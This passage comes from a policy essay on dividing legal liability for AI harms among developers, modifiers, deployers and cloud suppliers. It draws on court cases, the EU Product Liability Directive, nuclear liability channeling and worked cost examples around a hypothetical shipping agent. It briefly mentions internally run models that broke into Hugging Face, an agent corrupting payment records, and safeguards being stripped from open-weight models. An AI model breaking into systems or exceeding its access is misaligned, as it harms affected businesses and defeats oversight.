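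Juries already divide fault this way in cases over driver-assistance software. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, assigning a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that no American jury had previously held a manufacturer liable for an Autopilot crash.

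### Misuse and the benefits of useful models

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it would make developers pay for harm even when they were right to release the model. He describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals money from a crypto wallet. If developers were strictly liable for misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft.

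He also thinks strict liability would make models less useful. If a developer has to pay whenever someone uses a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often. The developer would bear the full cost of the harm, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Weil proposes subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine question, and that governments are unlikely to create a subsidy detailed enough to do so.

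This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does, but a weaker one against the ARCH Act or Trout's proposal, which apply only to catastrophes. Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule, strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities, but doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can find flaws in simple code differs only in degree from one that can attack a power grid. A threshold based on deaths or dollars avoids that problem. But he also points out that a model that helps some attackers may help defenders more. Releasing it could then be the right decision even though some attacks would follow, and strict liability would discourage the release.

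Negligence law is also uncertain about misuse. Courts tend to excuse a careless company if they consider the misuse unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable" concept. AI companies' public warnings about misuse will make it harder for them to argue that it was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and states could reach different answers on AI. Ramakrishnan rejects the idea that developers should owe nothing for misuse, but he leaves the limits to the courts.

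Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law ignores the decision whether to release a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued in its defense that nobody could have prevented its model's dangerous behavior. *Lance* shows that courts can condemn a decision to sell, but its standard is demanding. A frontier model that helps millions of people would not meet that standard, even if releasing it was reckless.

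### Care by firms that cannot pay in full

Ramakrishnan's next argument builds on Shavell's finding that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it has no safety program. The developer can choose one of three programs. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

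| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer, with only $5 billion to lose, chooses the basic one. A negligence rule leads to a better choice if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer then chooses the advanced program, because spending $50 million to avoid liability is better than the $60 million it can expect to lose with the basic one.

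Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program seems inconsistent with his own numbers. If courts demanded that program, a developer that cared only about its expected costs would stay with the basic program and risk bankruptcy, because it would rather expect to lose $60 million than spend $200 million. In practice, managers may fear bankruptcy more than this calculation implies, and a jury might be lenient toward a developer that had done more than the minimum.

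The argument works better for the deployer of the shipping agent. Under strict liability, the deployer would not spend $15 million a year on human approval of large payment changes. Under negligence, if courts consider human approval part of reasonable care, skipping it would expose the deployer to a 1% chance each year of losing $2 billion. That is an expected loss of $20 million a year, so the deployer would pay for human approval.

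### Proving which mistake caused the harm

A careless firm is liable only if its carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped a safety test, victims must show that the test would have stopped the release or led to a safeguard that would have prevented their injury. Weil sees this burden as another reason for strict liability, since nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings.

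Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but an appeals court still held the defendant liable for full damages. In lawsuits over DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, some courts let victims who could not identify the manufacturer recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

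These cases are less useful for the shipping agent. The DES manufacturers all sold the same drug, so market share was a reasonable measure of the risk each created. The agent's training, fine-tuning and permissions are different kinds of possible cause, and no similar measure exists for comparing them.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine." If a model clearly misbehaves, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent on that basis alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Lior similarly argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the software. Both ideas make it easier to show that something went wrong, but not which of several firms was responsible. A developer would argue that its model had behaved normally until the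 modifier changed it.

### Defective products in American law

Victims could also sue under product liability law, which covers sellers as well as manufacturers. If courts treat AI as a product, the developer, the modifier and a deployer that sells an AI service could all be defendants. But courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on the maker of a sound component when another company builds it into a defective product. A developer would use this defense if the modifier or deployer had introduced the flaw.

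American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot, that it was. The classification can greatly affect what evidence victims need. In California, once a victim shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

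The law covers only products that a company has sold or distributed, so it would probably not apply to models that a developer was running internally, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan also worries that it directs a jury's attention to the finished product, when the real failure may have been too little testing or employees who ignored warnings about how a customer was using the model. He is open to strict liability for glaring malfunctions, but only as an addition to negligence.

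### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

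The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for its defects. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and was added under the manufacturer's control. A model built into a shipping agent could be such a component. The component maker has a defense if the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer or authorized representative.

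If several of these companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable. The one that pays can usually seek recourse from the others under national law. The companies cannot take away a victim's rights by contract or reduce what they owe by showing that someone else's conduct helped cause the damage. A victim's own fault can reduce the amount owed.

The Directive makes proof easier for victims. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the company can try to rebut that presumption. In most countries,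 manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. If a frontier model has abilities that surprise its own developer, this defense could bring back much of the argument about what the developer should have known.

The Directive combines strict liability with several liable parties, so the law can remove the need to prove carelessness without naming a single liable operator. But the Directive does not make a business liable for merely using someone else's AI product. Only individuals can claim, and only for personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The businesses in the shipping case would have to rely on national law. CSIS doubts that the Directive will change much even for individuals, because the 1985 version produced few cases and even fewer successful claims.

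### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing whether the vendor of an AI tool is liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley and other job applicants sued Workday, which sells screening software to employers. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and was rejected every time.

Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court has so far let applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers for what its own AI does, but not for screening based on criteria that an employer chose. This division by conduct resembles the one Ramakrishnan favors, although the case concerns civil rights law, not negligence.

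*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights law did not apply to it. The judge called this argument "odd," according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates.

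The parties next dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two November 10 filings in which Workday opposed a wider class action and asked the court to break up the age group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says two different companies built the disputed features and each customer chooses which to switch on. The court will hear arguments about the class action on March 9, 2027.

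The case also shows how hard it can be to collect evidence for dividing fault. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because the data belongs to the employers. Workday's role is also disputed, since CSIS describes the company as a deployer and Workday says it is only a vendor. No one could use a law that made the deployer solely liable until this dispute was settled.

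### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

CSIS argues that the Price-Anderson Act would fit AI badly. The act covers about a hundred reactors, run at known sites by a small number of companies that one federal agency regulates. Tens of thousands of organizations have built AI models into their work, through millions of integrations. An accident at one nuclear plant does damage in one area, but a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once.

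CSIS concludes that an AI version of the nuclear act would need new ways to certify that a covered accident had happened and to divide the first layer of losses among the firms in the chain. It still recommends layers of private, industry and government money like those in the nuclear scheme, so it objects to copying the act as a whole.

A supporter of channeling can accept all these facts and draw the opposite conclusion. CSIS itself says that an important share of the risk is concentrated in the model, and there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If one flaw causes losses at ten thousand businesses, directing every claim to the developer is simpler than holding ten thousand disputes over which deployer should have noticed the flaw. A channeling law only needs to identify who pays, no matter how many integrations the harm could appear in.

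This reply is convincing for failures that start in the model. It is less convincing for accidents caused by one deployer's settings, because those risks are spread across tens of thousands of organizations. A law could channel liability to the developer only for model failures, but someone would then have to decide whether the model had failed, which nobody knows in the shipping case. If the law instead made the developer pay whenever its model was involved, the developer would be insuring every customer against that customer's own carelessness.

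### The costs of dividing liability

Dividing liability is slow. A tort claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, although most viable claims settle first. The Workday case began in 2023, and the court is still deciding who can sue together. When there are several defendants, each has a reason to hire experts who blame the others, and each may hold evidence that the victims need.

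Further gaps in liability arise when the companies involved are in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled. Victims could end up with a claim only against the local company, which has less money.

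The threat of lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, since a worrying test result may later help a victim's lawyer. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence liability has this drawback and doubts that strict liability would fix it. He concludes that liability is no substitute for regulators who can make developers investigate and reduce risks.

Dividing liability also brings back the duplicate insurance that nuclear lawmakers wanted to avoid. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies provide at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. If all four firms in the shipping case bought $50 million of cover, they would have $200 million between them, less than 2% of the loss. Ordinary business insurance may not help either. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, and one insurer's exclusion applies to any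 claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI.

Contracts can then shift the cost back to smaller firms. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Outside victims have not agreed to this limit, so they can still sue OpenAI for more. But a deployer that pays them may be able to recover only a year's fees from its developer, even if a court has attributed most of the fault to the model.

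### The $12 billion accident with fault divided

Before an American court could divide fault in the shipping case, the victims would have to show that the firms owed them a duty of care. Negligence law usually lets people recover for physical injury and property damage, but for purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Corrupted records and lost sales might not qualify. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases in which an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Without such a change, the victims might recover nothing.

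Suppose they overcome this obstacle, and the court finds the developer 50% at fault for poor testing, the modifier 20% for careless fine-tuning and the deployer 30% for giving the agent too much access. It finds that the cloud provider had no warning of the danger and did nothing wrong.

Without joint and several liability, each firm owes only its own share. The developer pays $6 billion. The modifier owes $2.4 billion but has only $50 million, and the deployer owes $3.6 billion but has only $2 billion. The victims receive $8.05 billion, or about 67 cents for each dollar they lost.

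With joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $12 billion from the developer. The developer can then seek contributions from the other two firms, but they have only $2.05 billion between them. It therefore bears $9.95 billion, or 83% of the loss, though the court assigned it half the fault. The table shows how the results change if the court divides the fault differently.

| Fault of developer, modifier and deployer | Victims receive without joint and several liability | Victims receive with it | Developer's final cost without it | Developer's final cost with it |
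|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 30% | $8.05 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion | $9.95 billion |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | $3.25 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | $9.95 billion |
| 0%, 60%, 40% | $2.05 billion | $2.05 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

If each firm owes only its share, victims recover little whenever most of the fault lies with a firm that can't pay. Joint and several liability prevents this, but only if the court finds the developer at least slightly at fault. The developer then pays the same amount whether its share is 10% or 50%, because the other firms have run out of money. This comes close to making the developer the single liable party, except that victims must first prove its fault. The developer would also have a very strong reason to fight that finding, since even 1% of the fault would cost it $9.95 billion.

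## Whether cloud and chip suppliers should be protected

In the shipping case, the cloud provider owed nothing because the court found that it had no warning of the danger and did nothing wrong. A law that protected suppliers, as nuclear law does, would bar the victims from suing the provider even if the provider had ignored fifty complaints about the agent. Protection makes the biggest difference to careless suppliers, since careful ones can often win in court anyway.

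Nuclear lawmakers agreed to protect suppliers from liability because they feared that suppliers would otherwise stay out of the industry and that separate policies for each company would use up scarce insurance. AI suppliers are in a different position, especially cloud providers, which can switch off the servers they rent out.

### The case for protection

A chip maker or cloud provider usually knows little about the models its equipment runs. The same processors can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or render a film. Encryption and privacy commitments often stop a cloud provider from looking at a customer's data, and looking might not help much, because even developers can't reliably tell from a model's parameters whether an agent built on it will corrupt payment records. A strictly liable provider would mostly pay for accidents it couldn't foresee, and it would pass the cost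 on to all its customers, including those whose work has nothing to do with frontier AI.

Insurance would be harder to arrange for a supplier than for a developer. According to CSIS, insurers' most basic problem with AI is that they can't see which models their clients run or for what purpose. A cloud provider often can't see this about its own customers, so its insurer would know even less. That insurer would also be covering accidents at thousands of customers under a single policy.

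Shielding suppliers from liability would also shorten lawsuits, as it does in nuclear law. Without that shield, victims' lawyers have a reason to sue a chip maker even on a weak claim, because a rich company may settle to avoid paying for a defense.

The nuclear argument that suppliers will refuse to supply without protection from liability is much weaker for cloud and chip companies. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes cloud computing as a $600 billion market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. These companies built their AI business without the protection that nuclear suppliers have. They might become more cautious if a court ordered one of them to pay billions of dollars, but so far they have been competing for AI customers.

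### What a cloud provider can see and stop

Unlike a valve manufacturer, a cloud provider supplies its service continuously. According to GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, providers can already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it, and can restrict or shut off access at any stage. A chip maker that has sold its processors usually can't do either. The case for protecting chip makers is therefore considerably stronger than for protecting cloud providers.

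Measuring computing power reveals some dangers better than others. Training a frontier model stands out in the billing records because it takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. The shipping agent's software would use an ordinary amount of computing power, so it would look like any other business program.

Several proposals would require cloud providers to find out who their customers are, as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government introduce such a scheme to identify emerging risks earlier. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, had already proposed the idea. *How to Regulate the Cloud* includes know-your-customer requirements among its options for regulating the industry and provides sample legislation.

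Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* gives an example of what can happen without such a requirement. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The article adds that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed know-your-customer rules for the cloud.

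These rules would mainly help against customers who hide their identity or secretly train a dangerous model. They would have helped little in the shipping case, where the provider knew who the deployer was and had no reason to distrust it. A duty to act on credible warnings would have been more useful. If hundreds of businesses had traced corrupted records to one account, the provider could have suspended that account without understanding anything about the model.

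Such a duty needs limits. A provider that faced unlimited liability for acting too slowly might suspend customers at the first complaint, even a false one from a competitor. Suspending an agent that schedules hospital deliveries could also cause serious harm. A law could protect a provider that investigates promptly and makes a reasonable decision, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The largest cloud companies also have far more money than most other firms in the chain. Suppose again that the developer in the shipping case could pay only $3 billion, so that exclusive liability would leave the victims with 25 cents on the dollar, but that a careless cloud provider could pay $100 billion instead of $400 million. If the law made the two firms jointly and severally liable, the victims could recover everything. The provider's wealth is therefore a good reason not to shield it when it has been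 careless, but a poor reason to make it pay when it has been careful.

### How protection removes the incentive to prevent harm

Suppose a cloud provider could spend $2 million a year on a team to investigate warnings about its customers' AI systems, and the team would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.3% to 0.2%. That reduction is worth $10 million a year to society, five times what the team costs. But a provider fully protected from liability would save nothing by preventing the accident, so it has no financial reason to hire the team unless someone else pays for it.

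The liable operator might pay for the team. If it had to cover the whole $10 billion and had the money to do so, the team would save it an average of $10 million a year. It would pay the provider an extra $3 million for the service, and both companies would gain. But if the law capped the operator's liability at $1 billion, the team would save it only $1 million a year, less than the $2 million the team costs, so the operator would not pay.

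Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *Δp* the amount by which it lowers the probability of the accident, and *K* the most the operator can lose. The operator gains from buying the precaution only if

*Δp* × *K* > *c*.

Here *K* would have to be more than $2 billion. A low cap on the operator's liability therefore weakens safety at both the operator and its suppliers, because the operator takes less care itself and stops paying its suppliers to take care. Bankruptcy has the same effect as a cap if the operator can't pay more than $1 billion.

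Contract prices work best when the operator knows what precautions the supplier could take and can check that the supplier takes them. A frontier developer that rents an entire data center can negotiate for an investigation team and inspect its work, but a small company that rents a few servers on standard terms can't. Sharing the team's cost is also difficult. If ten developers used the same provider and each accounted for a tenth of the risk, the team would save each of them $1 million a year, so none would pay $2 million for it alone. The provider could charge each developer $200,000, but each would prefer the other nine to pay.

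Prices give providers no incentive to take precautions when the customer is the dangerous party. A criminal renting servers won't pay extra for a provider that checks customers' identities, and neither will a reckless startup with no assets to lose. Regulators can require these checks directly and fine providers that skip them, even if no accident has happened.

Recourse against the supplier can also restore the incentive. Its effect depends on how much the operator can recover and whether it must prove that the supplier was careless.

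| Rule | What the provider expects to save each year by hiring the team | Would it spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | Nothing | No |
| Recourse for the full $10 billion, without proof of carelessness | $10 million | Yes |
| Recourse for up to $1 billion, without proof of carelessness | $1 million | No |
| Recourse for up to $1 billion, only if the provider was careless | $3 million | Yes |

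The last result follows from Shavell's argument about negligence. If courts treat the team as part of reasonable care, a provider that hires it avoids recourse altogether. A provider without a team faces a 0.3% chance each year of owing $1 billion, an expected cost of $3 million. Limited recourse against careless suppliers could therefore work even if the law capped the operator's liability at $1 billion. But the operator would have to prove what the supplier should have done, and courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care means for a company that rents out computing power.

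### Suppliers that also build models

Supplier protection assumes that the supplier and the operator are different companies, but in AI they are often the same. Google designs AI chips, rents out servers, trains its own frontier models and has invested in Anthropic, a competitor. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run cloud services and build models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. *How to Regulate the Cloud* includes an appendix on the conflicts cloud companies face from doing business at several levels of the AI industry.

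A cloud supplier that also trains frontier models can't easily claim not to know how they fail. Its cloud division may know little about a particular customer's model, but the company has experts who could advise on warning signs. If it has invested in the developer, it may also receive information about the developer and share in its profits. Ordinary shareholders aren't usually liable for what a company does, and a large shareholding alone is a weak reason to make them liable. The reason is stronger if the investor also supplies the technology and influences safety decisions.

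A broad exemption for "cloud providers" could also encourage a developer to move the servers that run its model into a separate subsidiary and claim that the subsidiary only supplied computing power. The ARCH Act's conditions for exempting cloud providers are meant to prevent this. But a court applying them has to examine what the supplier did, and avoiding that inquiry was one of the main reasons for protecting suppliers.

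The nuclear industry may face a similar difficulty. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* asks whether reactor designers and builders should keep their protection from liability now that the industry is mature. It also notes that new reactor technologies are likely to change how these firms are involved. An AI supplier may be involved every day the system runs.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

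Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, shows how many roles one supplier can have. Setzer killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the language model LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and both left to start Character Technologies. In May 2023 the startup began using Google's cloud services, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model. Google also rehired both founders.

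In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the main claims against Google continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At this stage the court had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so it decided only whether they could support a claim.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The court said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips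 and cloud services. The court found that these allegations supported her argument that Google had substantially participated. It contrasted her case with an earlier one in which working with a carmaker on the design of its seats was not enough to make a company liable.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the startup's wrongdoing. She needed to show that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, rather than carelessly failing to notice it, and that it gave substantial assistance. The court found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective, because its employees had raised concerns that users would read too much meaning into LaMDA's answers.

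Against the claim of assistance, Google's lawyers could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided terrorists who used their platforms like any other customers. That case gives suppliers of routine services a strong defense. Judge Conway treated Google's case as different because Google allegedly offered its cloud services only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to the startup's needs.

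Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

The law professor Eric Goldman (2025) also criticized the decision. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he worried that it could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for harm from another firm's product. Suppliers might then offer only their own products, which would leave an already concentrated industry with fewer competitors. He also pointed out that Google might have evidence that it or the startup had dealt with the concerns from 2021.

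Goldman's second point is hard to dispute, since the court had not yet considered Google's evidence. His fear about all model suppliers is broader than the ruling justifies, because the ruling still required a defective component or substantial participation in the finished product. An ordinary cloud provider is at even less risk, because it did not help invent its customer's model and has no internal reports on that model's dangers.

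Large AI developers, however, often negotiate cloud services tailored to their needs. If courts followed Judge Conway's reasoning, a provider of such services might struggle to argue that its assistance was routine. Its best defense would be that it did not know about the wrongdoing, which would give it a reason not to ask what its customers are doing. A know-your-customer law would weaken that incentive.

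The case ended before any court decided whether Google was liable. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on January 7, 2026 showed Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, both founders and Google. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Dawn reported that the settlements also covered cases in Colorado, New York and Texas and that the companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid, if anything.

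A law that protected suppliers could have stopped Garcia from suing Google. She would have had to rely on Character Technologies, which her complaint described as a "shell" after Google hired away its founders and several other key employees. If a supplier can take over much of what makes a company valuable, protecting that supplier may leave victims with little to collect.

### How contracts shift the cost downstream

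Companies in the AI supply chain already use contracts to decide who bears a loss, and the most powerful ones usually push it toward their customers. OpenAI, for example, limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the deployer in the shipping case had similar terms and paid its developer $30 million a year, it could recover at most $30 million from the developer, or 0.25% of the $12 billion loss.

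Developers offer some protection through indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* describes indemnities for intellectual property claims over AI outputs as a basic form of cover. These would help a business sued by an artist over an image the model produced, but not a deployer whose agent had corrupted thousands of companies' records. Shoosmiths adds that AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens when customers use their products.

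A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes firms that build applications on other companies' models as the "squeezed middle." Such a firm may be unable to pass a loss to either the model's developer or its own customers. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that contracts may not cover the risks of agents at all. A customer support agent, for instance, might reset passwords and send messages without asking anyone, so it can do damage that a chatbot that only answers questions could not.

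The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent harm. The committee called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

The people who use AI may have little protection either. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, published a study of advanced AI assistants, including agents, with legal analysis by the law firm AWO. It found that the law in England and Wales gives businesses and individuals "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). It also found that no legislation specifically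 covers them. The finding concerns English law, but customers elsewhere can have the same practical problem if they have accepted terms that leave them with most of the loss.

Economic channeling in nuclear law and an AI developer's contracts can both leave a supplier paying little for harm. The Price-Anderson Act protects suppliers but also provides money to compensate victims, whereas an AI developer's contract can limit what the developer owes its customer without requiring anyone to insure the loss.

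A contract also can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. The freight companies and shops whose records the agent corrupted can still sue the developer, the cloud provider or anyone else the law makes liable. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that such claims in England depend mainly on negligence.

That freedom to sue may help victims less than it seems. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that victims may struggle to prove that a developer should have foreseen a particular use of a general-purpose model. Unless a contract shifts the cost, liability for negligence is then more likely to fall on the firm that built or deployed the application. Third parties may therefore end up claiming against the deployer even though no contract requires them to.

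A supplier can ask its customer to promise reimbursement for third parties' claims, but the promise helps only if the customer can pay. If the shipping victims won $400 million from the cloud provider, the provider could demand that money from the deployer under such a contract, but the deployer might already have spent its $2 billion on other claims. The contract would therefore protect the provider from small lawsuits but not in a catastrophe, when it would need protection most.

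The ARCH Act would void such promises to frontier developers. It would also override terms that limit liability or require arbitration for claims under the bill, so even victims who had accepted the developer's terms could sue for their full losses. Lawmakers could instead protect suppliers without leaving victims unpaid by requiring the liable operator to buy insurance that also covers its suppliers, as American nuclear plants do. In the shipping case, the developer would probably have had to buy this insurance.

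## Open-weight release: when no one party runs the model

In every version of the shipping case so far, the developer has run the model on its own machines. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Axios notes that this makes it even harder to decide who should pay. The business that deploys an agent may never have dealt with the developer, which may not know the business exists.

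### What a developer gives up when it publishes a model

A developer can take down its own download page, but nobody can recall the copies that people already have. The developer normally gets no records of how those copies are used and can't switch them off. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation by its chairman and the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The chairmen describe a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. They add that people could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Cloud providers can't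 always step in, because people can run some models without them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that fairly capable models run on one server, and weaker ones on a single graphics processor.

A developer that sells access to its model can add the cost of insurance to the price. One that gives its model away has no price to add it to, though it may also charge customers to run the same model for them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash, two companies in the House investigation, had not paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. They therefore have no contract under which to recover money from the developer.

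Nuclear law relies on an operator with a licence, a fixed site, day-to-day control and enough money. The table shows how far each feature applies to AI.

| Feature of a reactor's operator | Developer that runs its own model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A licence, so a regulator knows its name | Usually no licence, but only a few well-known companies | Nobody needs permission to run a copy |
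| A fixed site | A limited number of data centers | Copies run in many places at once |
| Day-to-day control | The developer can watch, update and stop the model | Each runner controls only its own copy |
| Ability to pay | Income from each use, and perhaps insurance | Downloads may earn nothing, and runners range from large companies to individuals |

The developer keeps important control over whether to publish the model and how thoroughly to test it first. Day-to-day control passes to whoever runs each copy. That may be a large company that victims could easily identify as the one to sue, such as Airbnb, which runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny, one of Airbnb's AI assistants handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day.

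The nuclear transport rules don't work for this change of control, because a developer that publishes a model still has it, and thousands of other people may have it too.

### How widely people use open-weight models

Open models are now widely used. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The best open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In a report summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), Hugging Face puts the gap at two to five months on some benchmarks.

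Chinese developers lead this market. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times (about 56% of the total), the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. In February, 70% of new modified versions were based on Chinese models. Download counts are a rough guide to usage, since automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and use it for millions of customers.

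Chinese models also lead by other measures, though their share varies. Hugging Face's chief executive said they accounted for 41% of all downloads from the site over the past year, more than any other country's models, according to Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) processed in the week to November 22. This is not a market share, because most companies also sell access directly, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use among research papers that used a single family of models.

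Most open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), another Chinese summary of Hugging Face's data. A victim who sues the American publisher of such a model may find that the original developer is in China.

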